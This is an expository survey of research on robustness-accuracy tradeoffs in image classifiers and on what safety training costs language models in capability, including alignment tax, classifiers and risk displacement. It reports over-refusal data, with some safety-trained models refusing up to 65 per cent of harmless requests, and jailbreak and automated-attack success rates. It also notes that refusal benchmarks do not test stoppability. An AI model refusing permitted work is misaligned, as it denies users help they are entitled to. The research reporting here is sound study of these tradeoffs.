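### A tradeoff proved for image classifiers

Machine-learning researchers have spent years on a similar dispute about image classifiers. An attacker can often make a classifier mislabel a photograph by changing the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. The standard defence is adversarial training, which repeatedly finds the most damaging small change to each training image and teaches the classifier to label the altered image correctly. This usually raises robust accuracy, the share of images the classifier labels correctly despite the worst change the attacker is allowed to make. But it tends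 to lower standard accuracy, the share of unaltered images the classifier labels correctly. Robustness limits what an outsider can make a system do, but it is not the same as controllability.

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves that the conflict between robustness and accuracy is unavoidable in a constructed case. The classifier must choose between two labels, +1 and −1, using one strong clue that matches the label 95 per cent of the time and many weak clues, each only very slightly correlated with it.

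With 10,000 weak clues, for example, each could equal the label times 0.03 plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. One such clue predicts the label barely better than chance, but averaging them all reduces the noise to a standard deviation of 0.01, so the average has the right sign more than 99 per cent of the time. If an attacker shifts every weak clue by 0.06 against the label, the average has the wrong sign more than 99 per cent of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong clue is right 95 per cent of the time with or without the attack.

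No classifier can combine the advantages of both. After the attack, an example whose strong clue is right looks exactly like an ordinary example whose strong clue is wrong, so the classifier must treat the two alike. The attacker can produce the first kind 95 per cent of the time, but the second occurs naturally only 5 per cent of the time, so robust accuracy can be at most 19 times the ordinary error rate. A classifier with 99 per cent standard accuracy has at most 19 per cent robust accuracy, and one with 96 per cent has at most 76 per cent.

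More data would not help, because the limit comes from the problem itself. Within this problem, the frontier is as permanent as Bode's integral. Tsipras and colleagues suspected that something similar explained the drop in standard accuracy on real images, but in their experiments the effect depended on the amount of data. Adversarial training improved standard accuracy when they had few training examples, especially on handwritten digits, and lowered it once they had enough.

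### Real images are further apart

The theorem applies to real photographs only if they resemble the constructed data. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues checked this in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) by measuring how far apart images of different classes are. They defined the distance between two images as the largest difference at any pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. If two images of different classes are more than twice the attack size apart, an attacker can't make them identical.

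| Dataset | Usual attack size | Twice the attack size | Smallest distance between training images of different classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet (larger photographs) | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 |

All four datasets passed this test once the researchers had removed a handful of duplicates and very noisy images. Yang and colleagues proved that a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists for any data separated in this way. This classifier assigns each image to the class with the nearest possible member. Suppose the classes are at least 2r apart and an attacker moves an image by less than r. The image is still less than r from its own class and more than r from every other, so the classifier still labels it correctly.

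Tsipras's constructed data are not separated, because the strong clue is sometimes wrong and noise can give the weak clues any value. Yang and colleagues concluded that the tradeoff in image classification comes from current training methods and is not inherent. They had measured only samples, so they could not rule out rare pairs of similar images from different classes missing from the datasets. Their classifier also needs the distance to every possible image of a class, including images nobody has taken, so the proof shows that a good classifier exists but not how to train one.

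The experiments still showed a large tradeoff in practice. On CIFAR-10, ordinary training gave 93.8 per cent standard accuracy and zero robust accuracy. TRADES, a training method with an adjustable weight on robustness, gave 85.6 per cent standard accuracy and 46.6 per cent robust accuracy at one setting. A higher weight raised robust accuracy to 48.6 per cent but lowered standard accuracy to 84.5 per cent. Adding dropout, a common technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training, moved the frontier outwards by raising both scores at both settings. At the higher weight, standard accuracy rose to 84.7 per cent and robust accuracy to 52.3 per cent.

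### The price in data

If good classifiers exist, training may so rarely find them because robustness needs more examples than ordinary accuracy does. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved that this can happen in a simple model, whatever the training algorithm. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, found a much larger gap. For a training set of any size, they constructed problems in which a perfect robust classifier exists and an ordinary accurate one is easy to learn, but every learning algorithm averages less than 51 per cent robust accuracy, at best barely better than guessing.

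The construction encodes the label in two ways. An arbitrary rule determines the label from a list of large features, each +1 or −1, and one tiny extra feature gives the label directly. An ordinary classifier reads the tiny feature, but an attacker can erase it, so a robust classifier has to learn the rule. For 50,000 training examples, the construction uses 22 large features, which have about 4.2 million combinations. The examples cover at most 1.2 per cent of these, and because the rule is arbitrary, they provide no information about the rest.

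Real images follow more helpful rules, but Prach and Lampert found signs of the same difficulty. They removed the directions in which CIFAR-10 images vary most, leaving about 2 per cent of the variation. An ordinary network still reached about 85 per cent accuracy on the remainder, using differences too small for a robust classifier to rely on. Doubling the training data added about 5 percentage points to certified robust accuracy, which counts only images for which a proof rules out a successful attack.

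The amount of extra data needed to recover the missing accuracy depends on how much protection developers ask for. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes cases in which protection against nearly all small changes, instead of every one, needs no more data than ordinary learning. A defender of conservation could say that the tradeoff has only moved from accuracy to data, but a data requirement that developers can meet, and that varies with what they ask for, is not a conserved total.

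### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Robust classifiers have improved a great deal, but most are still less accurate on standard tests than ordinary ones. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models from 2018 to 2024 with ordinary models. In comparisons between models with exactly the same architecture, the robust models' standard accuracy was lower by an average of 4 to 14 percentage points, depending on the dataset and type of attack. Only two robust models were more accurate than their ordinary counterparts, both by about 0.4 points, and one of those two was compared with a model whose architecture was similar but not identical.

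The loss in accuracy has shrunk over time. On ImageNet, robust models published in 2019 averaged 25 points below the best ordinary model available that year, and those published in 2024 averaged 14 points below. On CIFAR-10, the most robust model in the comparison had 93.6 per cent standard accuracy and 75.3 per cent robust accuracy. Both figures are far above those Yang and colleagues obtained with TRADES and dropout at the same attack size.

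Scale explains part of the progress. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) tested 36 vision models and found that ten times as much training data cut the success rate of attacks by 3.2 per cent on average, while a model ten times as large cut it by 13.4 per cent. Some models trained on carefully chosen images did better than others trained on far more images. The attacks, which included visual noise and changes of style, did not search for the worst possible change, so the figures are not directly comparable with Prach and Lampert's.

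Theorists have continued to prove results on both sides. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) adds another constructed setting in which adversarial training lowers standard accuracy even with unlimited data. In *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) prove a limit on how far adversarial training shifts the boundary between two classes from the most accurate one. For a classifier flexible enough to draw any boundary, the shift is at most a constant times the attack size ε if the most accurate boundary is smooth, and a constant times √ε if it has corners. By this measure, the loss of accuracy shrinks to zero as attacks get smaller.

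That result assumes that the two classes become clearly distinguishable away from the boundary between them. With finite data, the guarantee also needs a number of examples that grows exponentially with the number of features, by a factor of roughly 1/ε² per feature in a typical case, where ε is the attack size. For an attack size of 0.1 and ten features, that is about 10²⁰ examples, ignoring constants. Real images have thousands of features, so the theorem does not guarantee success with any dataset that people could collect, although less data may be enough in practice. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) still describes the tradeoff as hard to handle, but lists methods that have reduced it, including training with additional unlabelled images.

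The tradeoff is inherent in some problems and avoidable in principle in others, apparently including the standard image datasets. The disagreement has therefore narrowed to how much data and computing power it would take to remove the loss in practice.

Language models may face the harder kind of problem more often. A student and a poisoner can ask about a toxic chemical in the same words, so training on the text alone cannot teach a model to tell them apart. A model that must refuse the poisoner will also refuse the student, much as Tsipras's classifier must treat identical clues alike. Developers can reduce these mistaken refusals by giving the model more information, such as verified evidence that the person asking works in a laboratory.

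## What safety training costs in capability

The alignment tax on a benchmark is the drop in a model's score after safety training, so a fall from 70 to 66 is a tax of 4 points. If the score rises, the tax is negative, and *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) calls the gain an alignment bonus.

The measured loss in capability depends on which model a study uses as its baseline. A study that starts with a raw pretrained model measures the full loss from safety training. Many recent studies start with a released model that already has some safety training from its makers, so they measure only the loss from adding more.

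### Early results on small and large models

The first measurements came from Anthropic, and they were encouraging for large models. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) compared models with between 13 million and 52 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Its first experiments used a prompt, without retraining the models. The 4,600-word prompt, placed before each test, contained 14 invented conversations in which an assistant was polite, helpful and accurate. On two tests of writing Python code, the small models did much worse with the prompt, while the models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did better. On Lambada, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, the prompt slightly lowered scores for models of every size. Changing the question format affected those scores much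 more than the prompt did.

Askell and colleagues warned that interventions stronger than a prompt might reduce capability more. Bai and colleagues then tried one, using reinforcement learning to reward answers that people had judged helpful and harmless. They tested the models on seven benchmarks of knowledge and language. Small models lost capability, which the paper calls a "severe" tax. Models of the two largest sizes scored higher than their raw versions when the test gave no worked examples, and about the same when it gave some, but they did not improve on a trivia test. Models that had already learned to program also became better at it.

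Bai and colleagues suggest that larger models are less prone to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites old skills. They also warn that alignment research on small models alone could lead to wrong conclusions about large ones. Their training rewarded helpfulness as well as harmlessness, and learning to be helpful could account for much of the bonus. The experiment therefore measures the combined effect on capability, not the effect of harmlessness training alone. The two aims did conflict, in that a model trained mainly to judge one did much worse than chance at judging the other, although larger models handled both better.

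The same worry about forgetting arose with OpenAI's InstructGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, trained the model on people's rankings of its outputs. According to Bai and colleagues, OpenAI mixed pretraining into the reinforcement learning to stop benchmark scores from falling. A model trained this way has to keep predicting ordinary text while it learns to produce answers that raters prefer, which penalizes updates that damage its general knowledge. Ouyang and colleagues report only minimal losses on public benchmarks. People also preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. However, InstructGPT was not trained for harmlessness, so its small losses are little evidence of how much capability a model loses when it learns to refuse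 requests.

Averaging is a remedy that takes less computation. The developer keeps a copy of the model from before the training and blends its parameters with the new ones, so a parameter that moved from 0.2 to 0.6 might end up at 0.4. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which Yong Lin and colleagues found that reinforcement learning from human feedback weakened translation, reading comprehension and question answering. Averaging worked best of the remedies they tried, but a slight loss remained.

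Averaging can also undo part of the safety training. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* tested averaging on a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. Supervised fine-tuning on safety examples raised the model's score for refusing harmful requests from 44.8 to 90.5 but lowered its score for following instructions from 64.3 to 57.3. Averaging moved both scores back towards where they started, recovering 4.4 of the 7 points lost in following instructions but losing 23.8 of the 45.7 points gained in safety.

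### The tax on reasoning models

Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer, lost capability from safety training even when they were large. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned s1.1-32B, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals. It used two sets of examples: DirectRefusal, in which a short, fixed line of thought leads straight to a refusal, and SafeChain, in which the model reasons at length before it refuses.

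DirectRefusal cut harmful answers from 60.4 per cent of test questions to 0.8 per cent. But average accuracy on three tests of mathematics and science fell from 63.4 to 32.5 per cent, below the 40.8 per cent that the underlying model scored before any reasoning training. SafeChain reduced accuracy less, to 56.3 per cent, but left harmful answers at 30.8 per cent.

Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment on two other reasoning models built from the same base, using only GPQA, a test of graduate-level science.

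| Model | Safety examples | GPQA accuracy lost (points) | Fall in harmful answers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | DirectRefusal | 23.2 | 59.6 |
| s1.1-32B | SafeChain | 7.1 | 29.6 |
| DeepSeek32B | DirectRefusal | 15.2 | 44.4 |
| DeepSeek32B | SafeChain | 1.0 | 8.6 |
| LIMO32B | DirectRefusal | 14.6 | 28.3 |
| LIMO32B | SafeChain | 8.1 | −1.0 |

For each model, the set of safety examples that left it safer also reduced its accuracy more, which is why Huang and colleagues thought the tradeoff seemed unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training. But the accuracy lost per point of safety varies a great deal. With DirectRefusal, s1.1-32B lost 0.39 points of accuracy for each point of safety gained, and LIMO32B lost 0.52. With SafeChain, LIMO32B lost 8 points of accuracy and became slightly more harmful. A fixed tradeoff would not produce a loss with no gain, so something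 about the examples themselves was reducing accuracy.

SafeChain's examples came from a DeepSeek model related to DeepSeek32B, and Huang and colleagues suspected that training on text resembling a model's own output disturbs it less. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on s1.1-7B, a smaller model of the same kind. They had the model rewrite each safety example in its own words and then trained it on the result. If a rewritten passage was too long or turned into commentary on the task, they used the original instead.

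| Safety examples | Reasoning, original wording | Reasoning, rewritten | Safety, original wording | Safety, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 99.5 | 96.3 |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 98.4 | 98.1 |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 98.4 | 98.4 |

Before any safety training, the model scored 57.8 for reasoning and 38.3 for safety. With DirectRefusal, rewriting the examples cut the reasoning loss from 39.3 points to 9.1 but lowered the safety score by 3.2 points. With R1-ACT, it cut the reasoning loss from 36.7 points to 15.5 without lowering the safety score. Most of the original loss came from the style of the examples, not from what they taught. The remaining losses of 9 to 16 points are large, and with STAR-1, rewriting lowered the score on one of the four reasoning tests.

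Xie and colleagues also found that 10 examples were enough to produce effective refusals. This suggests that the model could already recognise harmful requests and needed only a few examples to start refusing them. If so, long safety training may do a lot of unnecessary damage to capability.

### Conflicting gradients

Another group of fixes keeps the training examples the same and changes how the model learns from them. Training adjusts the parameters in small steps, and at each step the gradient gives the direction that would improve the result fastest. The directions for safety and capability may conflict.

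Suppose a model has only two parameters, and the safety gradient gives an update of (3, 4), which raises the first parameter by 3 and the second by 4. Raising the first parameter harms capability, while changing the second does not affect it. The developer can drop the first coordinate and use (0, 4). For a small step, the gain in safety is proportional to 3 × 3 + 4 × 4 = 25 with the full update and to 4 × 4 = 16 with the trimmed one. The trimmed update therefore keeps 64 per cent of the safety gain and, to first order, does not reduce capability. But if the safety update had been (5, 0), trimming it would leave (0, 0), and no small step could make the model safer without making it less capable.

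With more parameters, the rule is to subtract from the safety gradient g the part that lies along a protected direction u, where u has length 1:

g − (g·u)u.

If the angle between g and u is θ, the trimmed update keeps a fraction sin²θ of the safety gain. That fraction is close to 1 when the two directions are nearly perpendicular and falls to 0 when they coincide. How much capability a model has to lose to become safer therefore depends on θ, which researchers have to measure.

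"First-order" means that the calculation treats capability as changing linearly over each step. The actual change is curved, so a small loss remains. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for its version of the method, the total loss is at most a constant times the sum of the squared step lengths. Halving every step and taking twice as many would halve that bound. The proof assumes limited curvature and covers only the capabilities whose gradients the developer has measured.

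*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* protects two directions, one for helpfulness and one for truthfulness. It estimates each from up to 200 examples and updates the estimates during training. In its most demanding test, the Qwen model went through supervised fine-tuning and then direct preference optimisation. Without the projection, its score for refusing harmful requests rose from 44.8 to 95.5, but its score for following instructions fell from 64.3 to 51.9. With the projection, the refusal score rose to 97.1 and the instruction score fell only to 64.0.

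The same treatment helped a Llama model with 8 billion parameters less. Its loss in instruction following shrank from 24 points to 9.6, but its refusal score also fell, from 99.9 to 94.5. The projection protects only two chosen directions, so other capabilities can still suffer. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the Qwen model lost 2.9 points with the projection and only 1.4 without it.

The paper's summary figure, average gain, makes the improvement look more general than it is. For Qwen, it rises from 34.0 to 42.7 per cent. The figure averages the percentage changes on ten tests, so a test with a very low starting score can dominate it. About 7.5 points of the rise come from one test of factual questions, on which the original model answered 3.3 per cent correctly, the projected model 3.0 per cent and the ordinary safety-trained model 0.5 per cent. The projection also lengthened supervised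 fine-tuning, which took 2 hours 56 minutes with it, 1 hour 49 minutes without it and 4 hours 5 minutes when the researchers mixed in general data.

Sun and colleagues remove part of the safety gradient when that part would harm reasoning and keep it when it would help. They combine this with reinforcement learning that rewards safe reasoning and correct solutions to mathematics and programming problems. On three DeepSeek reasoning models, capability hardly changed on average.

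| Model size (parameters) | Capability before | Capability after | Safety before | Safety after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.9 | 47.4 | 31.0 | 82.7 |
| 7 billion | 65.5 | 64.8 | 44.0 | 92.8 |
| 14 billion | 73.4 | 73.8 | 65.8 | 94.3 |

These results are much better than Huang and colleagues', though some losses are hidden in the averages. The 7-billion-parameter model dropped 6 points on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, and small gains on three other tests made up for less than half of that. Projection accounts for only part of the success. Without it, the same model scored 2.5 points lower in mathematics and 1.2 points lower in programming, so the rest must come from the mixture of training data and the design of the rewards. Sun and colleagues also trained the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1. The share of its responses with safe reasoning rose from 38 to 73 per cent, while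 its MMLU score fell from 86.6 to 85.3.

### Training only part of the model

If the conflict is concentrated in a few parts of the model, a developer could train only the others. In *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global*, Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026) looked for such parts among the attention heads, components that determine which earlier words a model draws on as it processes each new one. Before training, they gave each head a conflict score, which is high if the head's safety and capability gradients point in opposite directions and switching the head off affects general ability more than it affects refusals. They then ranked the heads by this score and trained one quarter of them at a time.

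| Llama model with 8 billion parameters | General capability | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 66.1 | 67.2 |
| All heads trained | 36.8 | 90.6 |
| Highest-conflict quarter | 56.0 | 91.8 |
| Random quarter | 57.8 | 94.4 |
| Lowest-conflict quarter | 61.3 | 92.6 |

Training only the lowest-conflict heads cut the tax from 29.3 points to 4.8 with no loss of safety. But training a random quarter of the heads cut it to 8.3, so most of the benefit on this model came from training fewer heads, and the rest came from using the conflict score to choose them. The choice of heads mattered far more on Qwen, where general capability fell from 76.9 to 73.3 with the lowest-conflict heads and to 54.8 with the highest-conflict ones. But training fewer heads also left Qwen less safe than training all of them (81.5 against 88.7), and the same was true of a Mistral model. Cai and colleagues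 report that the conflict score predicts the tax well, but each correlation uses only four groups of heads.

Combining the two ideas worked better on the Llama model than using either alone. Applying gradient projection to the lowest-conflict heads gave a capability score of 64.8, a loss of 1.3 points, and a safety score of 89.7.

Cai and colleagues also examined why the fully trained model's score on school mathematics had fallen from 87.4 to 20.8. One question asked for the total number of frogs in two lakes, one with 45 frogs and the other with 20 per cent fewer. The fully trained model answered 66 without any working, while the model with selected heads worked through the steps and got 81. In other cases the fully trained model refused harmless questions. At least part of the measured drop therefore came from a change in how the model responded, which may be easier to repair than lost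 knowledge.

### Refusing harmless requests

A model can keep all its knowledge and still become less useful if it refuses harmless requests. Researchers measure this over-refusal with requests that only sound harmful, such as how to kill a computer process. Sun and colleagues compared several versions of the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, including some that other groups had trained.

| Version | Harmless requests refused (%) | Safe responses to harmful requests (%) |
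|---|---|---|
| Original model | 4.7 | 51.7 |
| SafeChain | 2.0 | 59.3 |
| STAR-1 | 35.0 | 94.3 |
| RealSafe-R1 | 64.7 | 97.1 |
| SAVeR², no harmless examples in training | 47.7 | 99.0 |
| SAVeR², with harmless examples | 22.3 | 96.1 |

Adding harmless examples to SAVeR²'s training cut mistaken refusals by more than half but lowered safety by 3 points. This second version still beats STAR-1 on both measures in the table, so a different training method can improve both at once. But it refuses almost five times as many harmless requests as the original model did.

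Ordinary capability benchmarks don't detect refusals of harmless requests. The safety scores in Sun and colleagues' main comparison match those of the version trained without harmless examples. That version's tax was less than 1 point by the benchmark definition, but it refused nearly half of the harmless requests in these tests. Those requests were chosen to be confusing, so the model would refuse far less often in everyday work.

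### The cost of classifiers

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and screen its inputs and outputs with separate programs called classifiers. This avoids forgetting altogether, but the classifiers take computing power to run and block some harmless exchanges.

Anthropic trained its first Constitutional Classifiers, published in early 2025, on artificial conversations generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content, with a focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In automated tests, the classifiers cut the jailbreak success rate from 86 to 4.4 per cent. They also increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7 per cent and the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

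The successor, which Anthropic published in early 2026, starts with a check that needs little computing and draws partly on the model's own internal signals. Only suspicious exchanges go on to a classifier that needs more. Anthropic put the extra computing at about 1 per cent and the refusal rate on real traffic at 0.05 per cent. On a million ordinary requests, that is about 500 refusals, compared with 3,800 extra ones for the first version. The earlier figure counts only the increase over the unprotected model, so the two are not quite the same measure, but that difference could not explain such a large improvement.

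Few users would notice drawbacks this small, and they shrank within a year. They are small partly because the classifiers screen for a narrow set of dangers that rarely come up in normal use. A classifier that screened for every kind of harm would encounter many more borderline cases.

### How far to trust a falling tax

These experiments are strong evidence that safety and capability scores don't trade off at a fixed rate. Rewriting the same safety examples recovered 30 points of a model's reasoning score and lowered its safety score by 3, and better-designed classifiers used less compute while also making fewer mistaken refusals. Much of the capability loss that researchers measured in 2025 came from crude training methods. Anyone who still believes in a conserved tradeoff has to find the missing loss in something the scores don't measure, which is possible because the scores are incomplete.

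*Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) compared base models with their finished versions in 101 languages. Google's Gemma 4 lost an average of 9.5 points of accuracy, about twice the 4.7 that Gemma 3 lost. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 lost 1.0, about half the 2.2 that Qwen 3 lost. These figures reflect everything developers do after pretraining, not just safety training, but a benchmark in English would miss most of these losses.

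The same study shows how raw points can mislead. Guessing scores 50 per cent on its tests, so a model that falls from 55 to 52 per cent loses only 3 points but 60 per cent of its margin over guessing. A model that falls from 90 to 80 per cent loses 10 points but only a quarter of its margin. In languages with little training data, models start close to 50 per cent, so they can lose only a few points before they do no better than guessing.

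Small losses in capability are also hard to distinguish from noise. The mathematics test AIME24 has 30 questions, so the 3.3-point gain that Sun and colleagues report for their smallest model amounts to one more correct answer. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 papers on benchmarks, of which only 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. It also cites a study of 60 benchmarks in which 29 were highly saturated, meaning that the best models' scores had bunched together. On a saturated test, a real loss of ability may barely change the score.

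The safety side of the comparison is even less certain, because researchers tend to test a method on the kinds of harm it was built to prevent. The model that Xie and colleagues trained on R1-ACT scored 98.4 per cent for safety on three tests, yet it gave harmful answers to 40 per cent of the questions in a fourth. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, automated attacks that searched for effective wording still succeeded 26 per cent of the time against the Qwen model trained with supervised fine-tuning and projection. A method that appears to reduce capability very little may improve safety less than its main score suggests, and it may have raised some other risk that nobody measured.

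Almost all of these tests count refusals, which are only a small part of controllability. None of the experiments interrupted a model partway through a long task or checked whether it would accept a correction that conflicted with its instructions. Training models to refuse dangerous requests now reduces their capability much less than it used to, but these benchmarks don't measure how much capability would be lost by making a capable agent reliably stoppable.

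## Whether suppressed risk reappears elsewhere

If safety training has drawbacks that benchmark scores don't measure, they may appear as increases in other risks. Risk displacement occurs when a measure that lowers one risk raises another. If the tradeoff is conserved, displacement always happens and the increases match the decreases. The weaker claim that safety measures often have side effects predicts that some other risks will rise, some will fall and some will stay the same.

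### Nine risks in 32 models

*One Risk Down, Another Up* (Meng, Cong and colleagues, 2025) tested whether defences, changes intended to lower one kind of risk in a language model, raise other risks. It compared 32 models that had each received a defence with the same models before the defence, using nine measures in three categories.

| Category | What the three measures record |
|---|---|
| Safety | Toxic language; compliance with harmful requests; refusal of harmless requests |
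| Fairness | Failure to recognise stereotypes; agreement with stereotypes; willingness to answer questions built on them |
| Privacy | Disagreement with people's judgments about privacy; willingness to reveal private information on request; leaks of email addresses from the training data |

Meng and colleagues produced 18 of the models by applying six defences to three small models, two from the Llama family and one from Google's Gemma family. Two defences targeted each category. The inventors of various defences had already released the other 14 models. For every model, the researchers looked at the six measures outside the category that its defence targeted. They set aside 26 comparisons in which the risk started close to zero and barely moved, which left 166.

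They ran each pair of models five times with matched random seeds and counted a change as significant if one as consistent would occur by chance less than 5 per cent of the time. By that standard, 128 of the 166 comparisons (77.1 per cent) showed a side effect.

| Models | Comparisons | Other risk rose | Other risk fell | No clear change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 produced for the study | 97 | 42 | 37 | 18 |
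| 14 already released | 69 | 41 | 8 | 20 |
| All 32 | 166 | 83 | 45 | 38 |

A risk other than the target rose in half of all comparisons, which should worry any developer who tests a defence only against its target. But in 45 comparisons another risk fell, and sometimes several fell together. When Meng and colleagues applied direct preference optimisation to the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the defence met its safety target and all six other risk scores fell, by between 3 and 62.5 per cent. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, dropped by 0.01 points.

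Whether a side effect was harmful or beneficial depended on the method and the model. One privacy defence made the smallest Llama model comply with 35 per cent more harmful requests, while another made it comply with 8 per cent fewer. Direct preference optimisation worsened that model's judgments about privacy but improved those of the other two models. A law that fixed total risk would have to hold whichever method a developer chose.

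If fairness and privacy risks had a fixed total, lowering either one would raise the other. In the models produced for the study, fairness defences raised privacy risks in 14 of 17 comparisons and lowered them in 2. But privacy defences raised fairness risks in 5 of 15 comparisons and lowered them in 6.

The significance tests support less than the headline percentage may suggest. All five runs used the same trained model, so the tests show that this model changed, but not that the defence would have the same effect if the model were retrained. Some of the significant changes were also tiny: one defence lowered a fairness risk by only 1.9 per cent.

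### Ruling out general damage

A defence might raise other risks merely because it damages the model. This is unlikely to be the main explanation for the 18 models produced for the study, since the largest loss on MMLU was 2.36 points. Meng and colleagues report no such check for the released models, where increases in risk outnumbered decreases by five to one, so general damage could account for some of those increases.

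Another possibility is that any further training disturbs a model's behaviour. To test this, the researchers took four cases in which a defence had raised another risk and trained the original models on school mathematics problems instead. They matched the learning rate, number of steps and amount of data per step.

| Model and defence | Risk that rose | Change after the defence | Change after mathematics training |
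|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, privacy defence | Compliance with harmful requests | +35.2% | −5.8% |
| Llama 1B, fairness defence | Disagreement about privacy | +35.7% | +10.1% |
| Llama 8B, fairness defence | Disagreement about privacy | +19.6% | −12.5% |
| Gemma 2B, fairness defence | Compliance with harmful requests | +56.3% | +19.9% |

Harmless training produced about a third of the rise in risk, or somewhat less, in two cases and lowered the risk in the other two. Most of the displacement in these four cases therefore came from the defences.

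Simple tests can also miss displaced risk. One released Mistral model, which its makers had trained to be safer, was no more willing than before to reveal private information on request, but it leaked 60 per cent more email addresses when researchers used prompts designed to extract them from its training data. The same training method made the smallest Llama model 31 per cent less willing to answer direct requests, so a developer who tested only those would have concluded that privacy had improved, even though the model's leaks rose by 13 per cent.

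### Why the scores cannot be summed

Conservation is a claim about total risk, but these nine scores have no meaningful total. The score for harmful requests is the proportion that the model fails to refuse. The score for privacy judgments is (1 − ρ)/2, where ρ is the correlation between the model's judgments and people's. On the smallest Llama model, one defence raised the harmful-request score from 0.37 to 0.50, which means that the model complied with 13 more harmful requests in every hundred. Another defence raised the privacy score by a similar amount, from 0.32 to 0.44, which means that the model's correlation with human judgment fell from 0.36 to 0.13. Nobody has established how large a fall in correlation is as bad as a given rise in compliance, and Meng and colleagues warn against comparing absolute scores across risks.

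Percentage changes don't solve the problem. A rise in risk from 1 to 3 per cent is a 200 per cent increase, while a rise from 40 to 60 per cent is only a 50 per cent increase, although it affects ten times as many cases.

No set of positive weights can keep the total constant for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, because every score fell. Weights can balance the total when one score falls and another rises. For example, if a defence lowers one score by 0.2 and raises another by 0.1, the total stays the same if the second score counts double. But for the total to be conserved, the same weights would have to work for every other defence.

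The loss could still have appeared as more refusals of harmless requests, which the comparisons of safety defences did not include. Even then, the tradeoff would be conserved only if the extra refusals always cancelled the improvements elsewhere.

### Removing the side effects

If displacement were unavoidable, no change to the training method could prevent it without giving up the original benefit. Meng and colleagues tried to prevent it by finding where in the model it arose. They looked for neurons, a network's computing units, that affected both the risk a defence targeted and the risk it raised, then raised and lowered each one's activity. For some neurons, any change in activity reduced one risk and increased the other. They found between 30 and 185 of these neurons in each of the seven cases they examined.

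Resetting these neurons to their original activity undid between 21.5 and 94.8 per cent of the rise in the affected risk, measured by the probability that the model would begin a risky answer. In the four clearest cases, resetting the same number of similar neurons chosen at random undid less than 1 per cent.

The researchers then froze the parameters of the conflicting neurons and repeated the defence training, so that only the rest of the model could change. Each model trained this way had to meet the same target as the original defence.

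| Model and defence | Risk score before the defence | With the defence | With neurons frozen | Share of the rise removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, fairness | 0.321 | 0.436 | 0.396 | 35% |
| Llama 1B, privacy | 0.371 | 0.502 | 0.419 | 63% |
| Llama 8B, fairness | 0.297 | 0.355 | 0.310 | 78% |
| Llama 8B, privacy | 0.590 | 0.599 | 0.590 | 100% |
| Gemma 2B, fairness | 0.319 | 0.377 | 0.262 | 196% |

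An offset above 100 per cent means that the affected risk ended up lower than before the defence. The Gemma model became fairer by the study's criterion, and its judgments about privacy also improved. All five frozen models scored slightly higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, than the versions with the ordinary defence, though slightly lower than the original models.

These were five selected cases, and the researchers tracked only one side effect in each, so a third risk may have risen unobserved. Even so, the second risk clearly did not have to rise for the first to fall, because the defence had been changing neurons that it did not need to change.

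### Drift between the layers of a model

*Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, August 2026) reports a result that looks much more like a waterbed. It examines why some models become less safe after further training on harmless reasoning problems. The researchers fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 10,000 worked examples in mathematics, programming and general reasoning, and its rate of harmful answers to 300 dangerous requests rose from 10 to 20.3 per cent. In a 7-billion-parameter version, the rate rose from 13.3 to 25.3 per cent. The effect did not appear in a 14-billion-parameter version or in the models they tried from two other families.

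A language model processes text in layers, and each layer represents the text so far as a long list of numbers. The researchers ran the original model on 520 harmful requests, once with a refusal attached and once with a compliant answer. The average difference between the two sets of numbers at each layer gave them a "safety direction" for that layer. They then measured drift, d, which is how far the new training had moved the model along that direction. A negative d means the model moved away from refusal.

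Their remedy adds a penalty to the training objective:

0.5 × (average of d² over the chosen layers).

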